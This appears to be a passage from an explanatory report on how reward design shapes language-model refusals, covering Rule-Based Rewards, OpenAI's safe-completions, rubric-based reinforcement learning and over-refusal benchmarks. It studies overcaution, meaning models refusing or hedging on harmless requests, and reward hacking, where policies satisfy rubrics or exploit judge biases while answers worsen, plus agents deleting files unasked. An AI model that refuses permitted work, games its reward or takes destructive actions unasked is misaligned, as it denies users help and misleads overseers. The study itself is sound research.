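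Rule-Based Rewards develop this idea. The developer first writes a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets the right kind of response for each. Mu and colleagues wrote policies for erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with three kinds of response.

| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write a malware program | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help |
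| Soft refusal | Instructions for self-harm | An empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's feelings but declines to give methods |
| Comply | Classify or summarise text about a crime | A full and helpful answer |

The third row includes borderline requests, such as analysing hateful text without writing more of it. These categories show the scorer explicitly that a refusal would be a mistake.

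The developer next breaks each kind of response into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology, criticises the user's morals, changes the subject without reason, or complies with at least part of the request. Rules then classify combinations of propositions as ideal, acceptable but flawed, or unacceptable. If a prompt calls for a refusal, a judgemental refusal ranks below a polite one but above disallowed content. Any refusal is unacceptable if the prompt calls for an answer.

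Mu and colleagues give a language model, called the grader, the prompt, the answer and one proposition, and use its probabilities for "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. They multiply and rescale these estimates to get the probability that the answer belongs to each quality class. The grader was more accurate when asked about one feature at a time than when asked for an overall verdict under a long policy. To refine its instructions, the researchers labelled 518 answers by hand, far fewer than Sparrow's 14,000 conversations.

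The final reward adds these estimates to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y).

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight that says how much it counts. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of response. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each training prompt: an ideal one, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one. They then minimised

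loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a full answer 2.0 and a needless refusal 1.8. The loss is 1 + 1.8 − 2.0, or 0.8. If the fitted weights subtract 0.8 points for the refusal, the gap grows to one point and the loss falls to zero. After that, this pair gives no reason to increase the penalty further, so the helpfulness model still decides among acceptable answers.

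Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type were enough. Hand-picked weights generally led to more over-refusal than fitted ones, although some made the policy safer.

The rules also avoid the problem that ruined the first human-feedback policy. A reward model learns about bad refusals only if its training data contains enough of them, but the grader checks every answer the policy writes during PPO and immediately penalizes any refusal of a harmless prompt.

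### Rules compared with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three policies: one trained with rules, one trained on the corrected human data, and one trained only to be helpful. Researchers from the team judged the answers without knowing which policy had produced them. They considered 283 of the prompts harmless and thought 70 called for a refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either percentage is low.

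| Policy | Answers without unsafe content (%) | Harmless prompts not refused (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The human-feedback policy had the lowest F1 score, below even a policy with no safety data. This ranking depends on treating needless refusals and unsafe answers as equally bad. Compared with human feedback, the rules reduced needless refusals by 12.3 percentage points and increased unsafe answers by 2.7 points. A developer who considered an unsafe answer more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal would prefer the human-feedback policy.

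The advantage was smaller on public prompts. The rule-trained policy refused 0.5% of the relevant XSTest prompts, compared with 4.5% for the human-feedback policy. But it gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of risky requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, compared with 0.2% for the human-feedback policy. The two differences are nearly equal in size, so the choice between the policies depends almost entirely on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a refusal.

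XSTest can also understate overcaution. The human-feedback policy rarely refused XSTest prompts, but it refused 15.3% of the harmless prompts in the human evaluation, even though most of those prompts came from XSTest. Most of these refusals were therefore probably responses to real user requests that a moderation model had flagged and the evaluators considered harmless.

Mu and colleagues also added rules to two reward models that already favoured refusing. The rules cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points with the model trained on the human safety data, and by 10 points with the one trained on older data that reflected outdated guidelines. The rules could correct both models because the fitting process uses the total reward. The more strongly a reward model favours refusals on harmless prompts, the larger the penalty needed to put a good answer one point ahead.

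This correction depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged propositions with 94% accuracy on the hand-labelled answers, compared with 68% for a small one and 44% for the smallest. Over-refusal fell with larger graders while safety stayed about the same, so a weak grader can make the policy overcautious even when the written rules are sound.

Including a larger share of training prompts that called for refusal made the policy safer but increased over-refusal. The policy also over-refused more when Mu and colleagues skipped the supervised training on ideal answers that normally came before reinforcement learning.

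According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

### What written rules miss

Under Rule-Based Rewards, the prompt still determines whether the policy should refuse. Mu and colleagues labelled prompts automatically, and human annotators disagreed with about 10% of the hard-refusal labels. If some of those prompts were harmless, the rules rewarded the policy for refusing them, however accurately the grader judged the answers. OpenAI later developed safe-completions, a training method that scores the safety of the answer instead of whether the policy correctly refused (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025).

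A rule against refusing is also easier to write than a rule that identifies a useful answer. A grader can reliably detect "I can't help with that", but may classify a page of generalities as an attempt to comply. Mu and colleagues leave most judgements of quality to the helpfulness model, and acknowledge that rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as producing a good essay.

Researchers now often call such lists of criteria rubrics and use them to train models for many tasks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a policy can satisfy a rubric while its answers get worse. After a policy was trained on medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges were leading models from three companies, so the problem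 was probably what the rubric left out rather than how they applied it.

The same could happen on borderline prompts, though that experiment didn't concern refusals. If a rubric checks only that an answer doesn't refuse, contains no dangerous detail and mentions the risks, a policy can get full marks with warnings and stock advice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "criterion bleeding" for cases where a policy meets one criterion at the expense of another. Its example is the stock phrasing that Anthropic saw in overtrained constitutional models, which met the safety criterion but gave less balanced answers.

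A policy can also exploit faults in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge model known biases so that they could tell when a policy began to exploit them. In ordinary training, several biases can act at once and be hard to separate. A judge with a slight preference for disclaimers could push a policy towards hedging even if no rule requires it.

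Some remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. RubricArmor's own method repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither method guarantees that a rubric will include a criterion for usefulness on sensitive prompts.

### Rubrics for models that use tools

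When a model can search the web, send messages or delete files, judging only its final answer leaves out much of what it did. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scored the whole sequence of actions on four points: whether the model used safe tools, gave them safe inputs, replied safely and helped with legitimate tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote criteria for each training task. Ordinary code checked nearly all of them, and a judge model decided only whether a reply was a refusal.

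They compared this with two simpler rewards. The first, a refusal rule, rewarded the policy for refusing harmful requests without using tools, for using any tool on harmless requests, and for using only approved tools on sensitive ones. The second was Qwen3Guard's safety verdict. The table gives the average risk score across four safety tests, where lower is better, and the score on a general test of tool use.

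| Reward | Qwen3-8B risk | Qwen3-8B tool use | Qwen3-14B risk | Qwen3-14B tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Refusal rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Guard model | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

The rubric clearly made the smaller model safer, but on the larger one it beat the refusal rule by less than two points. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, stopped using tools properly under both simpler rewards but kept working under the rubric.

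Asking for confirmation can be a useful alternative to refusing or complying. In one example, a user asked each model to clear unnecessary files without saying which ones. Most of the models trained by other methods deleted files, risking permanent data loss, while the rubric-trained model asked for confirmation first.

Removing the helpfulness criteria lowered the tool-use score by 2.1 points and slightly improved safety. Loye and colleagues take this as a sign that these criteria prevent over-refusal. However, they did not separately test harmless requests that look dangerous, and only 118 of their 2,353 training tasks were benign.

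## What changes when the reward judges the answer instead of the request?

When the reward judges the answer, a policy can score well by giving the safe part of what the user wants, rather than only by helping in full or refusing. OpenAI's safe-completions training works this way. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the company used it for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

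Two questions put to o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, show the problem OpenAI wanted to fix. Both asked for the same wiring and battery details for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full, with a parts list, when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the question asked more bluntly how to light the charge. This meant that someone planning harm could get the details by rewording the question, and that a fireworks technician who worded it badly would be refused.

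### Three kinds of response instead of two

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. To create training examples, developers give a reasoning model a sensitive prompt, the policy for its category, such as privacy or erotic content, and an instruction to consult that policy. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model that can read the policy removes the examples with unsafe answers. The developers then train the new model on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly complying or refusing.

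Safe-completions keeps both stages, but in the supervised examples the model picks one of three response modes. A direct answer fully addresses a harmless request. A safe-completion gives high-level guidance without operational detail, on subjects the policy restricts but doesn't ban. A refusal with redirection declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. Without these examples, the model would produce few partial answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

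### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

During reinforcement learning, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. One gives a safety score s, which runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor violations. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

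Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does the task the user set. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example through relevant alternatives or a clear explanation of a refusal. The helpfulness model combines them into one score, which is high if the answer does well on either.

The table compares the product with three other ways of scoring the same answers. The values of h and s are invented.

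| Answer | h | s | Safety alone | Equal-weight average | h − 10 × (1 − s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −9.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Partial, safe answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.80 | −0.3 | 0.63 |

A reward based on safety alone favours the refusal. So does a reward that subtracts a heavy penalty for each shortfall in safety, which is roughly what happens in Safe RLHF if the multiplier gets too high. With these numbers, any multiplier above 6 would favour the refusal.

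The partial answer scores highest under both the average and the product. The average gives the dangerous answer 0.50, close to the refusal's 0.55. If helpfulness counted for 60% of the average instead of half, the dangerous answer would outscore the refusal by 0.60 to 0.46. But the product gives 0 to any answer with a safety score of 0, however helpful it is.

The product still does not strictly rule out violations. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 would score 0.7, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.6. Training can therefore favour a mild violation that makes the answer much more useful.

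The product also tolerates more false alarms than the toy model, where refusing earned the higher average reward once the false-alarm rate passed 4%. Suppose a harmless full answer has h = 1, and the safety model wrongly scores it 0 with probability q and otherwise scores it 1. Its average reward is 1 − q, so a bare refusal with a reward of 0.1 does better only if q exceeds 90%.

The drawback is that the model gives up little reward by trying a dangerous answer. If the safety model missed 20% of fully detailed dangerous answers, they would average 0.2, twice the score of a bare refusal. Rewarding indirect helpfulness reduces this danger. If a refusal with a good explanation and useful alternatives had h = 0.6, the safety model would have to miss more than 60% of dangerous answers before they scored higher on average. But this also makes evasion more attractive on borderline prompts, where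 a redirection worth 0.6 would beat a harmless full answer if the safety model wrongly flagged more than 40% of such answers.

### Two comparisons on ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair shared an architecture and general training similar to o4-mini's and differed only in safety training. The models in the production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5), also differed in architecture, data and general ability.

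Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Automated graders marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. Another grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (where the user's intent is unclear) and malicious. This grader was cautious, so some prompts it labelled malicious were arguably dual-use.

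The table shows how the results in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* changed from refusal training to safe-completions. The helpfulness score is the average for safe answers only.

| Intent | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | Production pair, safety | Production pair, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
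| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 grade higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

In the controlled pair, which is the cleaner test, safety improved only on dual-use prompts. Much of GPT-5's 10-point gain over o3 on malicious prompts may therefore come from other differences between the two models.

On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than its counterpart. The researchers think the extra failures were probably mild, which fits a reward that tolerates small violations. In both pairs, a separate grader that did not see the policy judged that the safe-completion model's unsafe answers could do less harm than its counterpart's.

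OpenAI also ran 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a grade and left safety unchanged. The grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The evidence supports the training method as a whole, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the product formula. The two models in the controlled comparison differed in both their supervised examples and their reward, and OpenAI did not try an average or a penalty in place of the product.

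### What the helpfulness average leaves out

Averaging helpfulness over only the safe answers keeps a model from earning credit for dangerous help, but it can also hide a drop in helpfulness. Suppose a refusal-trained model receives ten dual-use prompts. It gives four full, safe answers (grade 4), four full answers that the grader marks unsafe, and two flat refusals (grade 1). The average excludes the unsafe answers, so it is 3.0 over the other six. A safe-completion model gives the same four safe answers, replaces the unsafe ones with partial answers (grade 3), and adds alternatives to its two refusals (grade 2). Its average is 3.2 over all ten, even though it gives less help on the four prompts that had unsafe answers.

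Helpfulness appears to rise from 3.0 to 3.2, but the first model would average 3.4 if the four unsafe answers also counted as grade 4. By that count, users would have received slightly less of what they asked for. If the details really were dangerous, that loss is the purpose of the training. But some dual-use prompts come from fireworks technicians and students, and we can't tell from the published average how much help they lost.

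A comparison by human reviewers avoids this problem. For 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers compared both models' answers, including unsafe ones, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. In the other pair, they found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

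The reviewers' choices are the best evidence that helpfulness rose overall, but the published win rates combine all three kinds of intent. A model could win most of its comparisons by replacing flat refusals of malicious requests with polite explanations, and still give dual-use users less help than before.

### When a redirection counts as help

In the automated tests, a flat refusal received grade 1 for helpfulness. An answer that didn't help with the stated task but taught the user about safety or supported their wellbeing received grade 2. Grade 3 required a partial answer or alternatives that helped with the user's goal. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by just over one grade, so much of that gain could come from adding safety advice to refusals.

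That is a reasonable improvement for malicious requests, but on borderline prompts it could reward the habit Anthropic's first assistants had of offering stock advice instead of an answer. The training reward differs from this grading scale, but it also gives credit for alternatives and well-reasoned refusals.

OpenAI's own examples show how limited such help can be. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the pyrotechnic question, then told the user to consult safety standards, the manufacturer's data and a licensed professional. It also offered to write a circuit template without numbers, which a technician might find useful, but didn't include it in the answer. In an example from the supervised data, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out with earbuds hidden in a bag. In the model answer, the assistant says stealing is unethical and illegal, and recommends saving up for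 the earbuds.

A policy could exploit this credit by learning one courteous refusal with a list of generic offers and using it for every sensitive subject. Overtrained constitutional models developed stock reassurance in a similar way. OpenAI's results don't show whether its model did this, because an average helpfulness of 2 could come from safety advice on every prompt, or from flat refusals on half the prompts and useful alternatives on the rest.

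### How the policy and the request still matter

The safety score is only as sensible as the policy behind it, and OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour as part of this work. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that asked for anything too close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier to carry out, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". The model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves use, but not a detailed procedure.

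A more permissive policy should reduce refusals under almost any reward, including one that only checks whether the model complied or refused correctly. Some of GPT-5's improvement may therefore come from the new rules. Human reviewers preferred the safe-completion models without knowing the rules, which is some reassurance that the gains don't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety.

The reward still depends on the request. Each prompt's category determines which rules apply to the answer, and both reward models read the prompt. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the policy calls for refusing even information that would otherwise be acceptable. This is sensible, but a scorer that misclassifies a novelist's or security tester's request as a threat would still reward refusing.

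On some subjects, the policy rules out the useful answer. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general release of GPT-6 Astra helps with secure code review and patching but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a vulnerability is real. Both defenders and attackers need such code, and OpenAI plans to give defenders more access through a separate programme. If the policy classes any working exploit as a violation, the product reward will score a redirection above the exploit, however useful the exploit would be to the person asking.

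### Independent tests of partial help

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models' answers with the same kind of product, so any unsafe answer got zero. They wrote benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, and four rewordings of each dual-use prompt.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.42 across all the models. This is only modest support for OpenAI's approach, because the models differ in many other ways and GPT-5.4 also generated the test prompts.

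The results are less encouraging for answers that stay on a risky subject but leave out the details, which is close to what OpenAI's middle response mode asks for. Across the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, rated 58% of such answers to dual-use prompts unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for answers that did what the user asked. It rated only 19% unsafe among answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task. For example, a model might answer a question about defeating a lock with advice on choosing a better one.

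Uppaal and colleagues conclude that leaving out procedures doesn't reliably make an answer safe, because a general account can still reveal weak points or useful strategies. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, if models give high-level answers mostly to the riskiest ones. The judge also used its own standard of harm, so OpenAI's policy might allow some answers the judge rejected. On dual-use prompts, the judge's harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a four-level scale, compared with 0.56 for individual human raters.

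However, reframing a request as a safer task can also be evasive. For example, someone who is locked out of their own shed doesn't need advice on buying a new lock. A reward that favours reframing would have to check that the new task still serves the user's purpose.

Small changes in wording also affected safety. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, some answers were safe and others unsafe. GPT-5.4's safe answers were about equally useful across different wordings, so most of its variation came from switching between safe and unsafe answers. When the researchers showed it only the prompts it had answered unsafely, it often recognised that they called for a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had given dangerous detail. A reward that lets extra helpfulness outweigh a mild violation could produce this pattern,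 but the test doesn't identify the cause.

Two other tests suggest that partial help is still uncommon in some settings. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that read images as well as text, the GPT-5 family had the highest rates of safe completion, averaging only 7.9%. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave models protein-design tasks involving toxins and dangerous pathogens. GPT-5.5 refused 88% of these, so at most 12% of its responses could have been partial answers. The tests used the public service, where separate filters may also block answers, so the refusals can't be attributed to the reward alone.

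### Later OpenAI models and other laboratories

OpenAI's later results show that a model trained this way can still refuse too often. Uppaal and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as a product of safe-completion training. In the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it refused about 30% of benign prompts, twice the rate of GPT-5.2. The rate then fell to 8% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, the rate of unsafe answers to dual-use biology prompts rose from 4.5% for GPT-5.4 to 7.4% for GPT-5.5 and 8.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

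OpenAI says it added training data for GPT-5.6 in areas where earlier models had refused too much or too little. So the choice of training examples still seems to matter a great deal, as it did for models trained to refuse. Separate filters also block some dual-use help that the model might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

The method's name is now also used for a narrower metric. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", which measures only whether the model's answers and actions comply with policy, so a flat refusal of a dual-use prompt would pass. A separate chart compares safety on harmful requests with helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both. OpenAI also finds Astra less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Neither the rate nor the chart shows how much of a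 dual-use request the model answers.

Astra's caution also depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more readily, and on a wider range of dual-use subjects, when the company has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. A harmless user flagged by mistake may therefore get a refusal where someone else would get an answer.

Other laboratories have moved in a similar direction, though not necessarily with the same formula. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes training the model to prefer responses that comply with policy and are more helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* calls this similar in spirit, but notes that Anthropic did not explicitly combine scores for harm, direct help and indirect help. Oyster-I, another 2025 project, favours guidance and safer alternatives over flat refusals across a broad range of risks.

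## How overcautious are current models, and how much comes from the reward?

Current models refuse very few harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different filters, reports an over-refusal rate of 0% for the model alone and 0.34% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts. The two tests use different prompts, but a gap that wide almost certainly reflects a real improvement.

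Even so, users complained in 2026 that Fable was overcautious, because its filters blocked harmless requests before the model could answer them. A user who doesn't get a useful answer usually can't tell whether the cause was a filter, a system prompt or the model's training.

### What the latest figures measure

Anthropic tested over-refusal with prompts that concern sensitive subjects but that it considers appropriate to answer, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each model refused and the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmless response. The API gives software developers direct access to a model, here without a system prompt. Anthropic ran all these tests without the extra filters.

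| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0.34 | 94.67 | 99.53 |
| Fable 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 96.94 | 99.54 |
| Opus 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 96.34 | 98.54 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 1.54 | 96.67 | 99.20 |

A model can't do better than 0%, so this test can no longer measure progress on harder borderline prompts. Rates have gone both up and down between releases. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign prompts, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety* (2025). Those refusals were mainly of prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Anthropic has updated its tests since then, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

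An average over many subjects can hide overcaution in one of them. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in tests with the coding tool Claude Code. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 refused far more benign prompts than its successors.

### Answers that engage without helping

Anthropic counts a benign prompt as over-refused if the model "declined to engage". A vague or heavily hedged answer still engages with the prompt, so it probably wouldn't count as an over-refusal.

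When given harmful requests, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused what the user had explicitly asked for but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grader flagged many such answers as harmful because of the detail, although a search for refusal phrases would have counted them as refusals.

OR-Bench is an automatically generated collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Xue and colleagues scored models' answers to it by searching for stock refusals. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.1 judge whether each answer complied. A judge can catch more evasion than a phrase search, but judging compliance doesn't measure how useful the answer was.

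Some measures try to capture more than refusals. Anthropic also tracks what it calls "wet blanket" responses, after the nickname for someone who dampens others' enthusiasm. OpenAI's four-point helpfulness scale and the scores in *OpenSafeIntent* give partial answers less credit than full ones.

A developer could measure watered-down answers directly by comparing a released model with its "helpful-only" version, which has had no safety training. Judges would see both models' answers to the same harmless prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. If they regularly preferred the helpful-only answers even where neither model refused, the safety training probably made the released model less useful.

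Developers can also weaken answers on purpose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective on requests related to building frontier language models, such as designing the hardware that trains them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that recent models can accelerate their own development. A user may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do, and a test that counts refusals would miss it too.

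### Filters outside the model

Fable's filters are classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. When a filter blocks a request, an older Claude model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

A session can contain many messages, so filters didn't necessarily block ten times as many requests as the model refused. If each of ten messages had an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a filter, about 4.9% of sessions would include a block. Some of those blocks would also be correct.

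However, DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that the filters blocked nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. On the general index of another tester, Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks to the older Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Artificial Analysis counted Opus's answers towards Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that did this and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

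Researchers can isolate the effect of filters by sending the same prompts to a model with and without its filters. Fable and Mythos suit this test because they share weights (the numbers a network learns in training). But Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, so outside testers couldn't make the comparison.

Anthropic came close to this experiment in August 2026, when it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the change cut biology-related blocks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Because Anthropic changed the classifier and not the model, the reward used to train Fable 5 can't have caused the blocks that disappeared.

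Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all the blocks were in those two categories, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were on cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new filters are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that many of the earlier blocks added little protection.

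### The same model with a different system prompt

Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 already isolates the effect of a system prompt. The model refused none of the benign prompts on the API and 0.34% with the claude.ai system prompt, so all the refusals in this test depended on the system prompt. Llama 2 had shown a larger effect, refusing far fewer of XSTest's safe prompts without its system prompt.

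The claude.ai system prompt also made Fable 5.1 much safer. It added about 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless requests and prevented about 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests. By the same measures, Sonnet 5's system prompt added 95 refusals and prevented 253 harmful answers.

The reward could still have contributed to these refusals. Reinforcement learning can change how strongly a model reacts to safety instructions, so the same system prompt might have had less effect on an earlier version. A developer could check this by comparing refusals under that prompt in copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused nothing in this test, so any effect of the reward might appear only in hedging or on harder prompts.

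### Refusals learned from written examples

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on written answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues studied this kind of training without a reward model by fine-tuning two Llama 2 chat models and Google's Gemma-7B-it on 200 harmful prompts, 200 everyday ones and 100 borderline ones. GPT-4o wrote the target answers, which refused the harmful prompts and helped with the rest.

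The table shows what percentage of held-out prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset each model answered. GOAL is the researchers' method, which changes how the model learns from the same kind of data.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5 | 66.0 | 77.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Gemma slightly more evasive on this test but less evasive on XSTest, where the share of safe prompts it answered rose from 70% to 81%. Both Llama models became far less evasive. A model can still fail to answer 34% to 42% of hard borderline prompts after training with correct examples, but these mixed results are not evidence that supervised training generally creates over-refusal.

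All three starting models had also been through RLHF, so some of the remaining refusals may have come from an earlier reward. In Xue and colleagues' supervised experiment, refusals spread to harmless prompts that resembled the harmful training prompts, which is stronger evidence that examples alone can cause over-refusal.

Chen and colleagues analysed the gradients to explain why correct examples don't solve the problem. A gradient records how the loss on a training example would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. They found that the gradients from different harmful prompts were very similar. Refusals repeat much the same wording, so training on each one changes the network in much the same way. The gradients from helpful answers were more varied.

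Take a borderline prompt x with a helpful answer y and a refusal y′. The refusal margin is

m = log p(y′|x) − log p(y|x),

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. The margin rises as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the helpful answer. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the helpful answer, g′ for the gradient of the loss on the refusal, and h for the average gradient from harmful prompts. A small training step of size η on the harmful prompts changes the margin by approximately

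η × (g′ − g) · h,

where the dot is the dot product, which is larger the more closely two vectors align. If h aligns more with g′ than with g, learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes the model more likely to refuse this harmless one. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts were indeed more similar to g′.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, with h = (3, 0), g′ = (2, 1) and g = (1, 2). Then g′ − g = (1, −1), and a step on a harmful prompt raises the margin by 3η. A step on the borderline prompt, with its correct helpful answer, changes it by η × (1 × 1 − 1 × 2) = −η. It would take three such steps to undo one step on a harmful prompt, but the researchers' training set had twice as many harmful prompts as borderline ones.

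The correct example has so little effect because its gradient points partly in the direction that the harmful prompts share. A step in that direction makes both answers more likely but increases the refusal's likelihood more. GOAL finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of borderline examples. In the two-parameter example, g becomes (0, 2), and a step on the borderline prompt lowers the margin by 2η instead of η. GOAL leaves the harmful gradients unchanged so that the model still learns to refuse dangerous requests.

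GOAL also trains the network to represent harmful and borderline prompts differently. In two-dimensional plots of Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal activity, the two kinds of prompt looked separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more in deeper layers. This overlap doesn't prove that the network has lost the distinction, since the prompts could still differ in dimensions the plots don't show.

The gradient change has better support, because the researchers also tested it without the second component. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, it raised compliance by 6 to 11 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, and safety scores changed by about a point at most. This suggests that shared gradient directions cause some over-refusal, at least in older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

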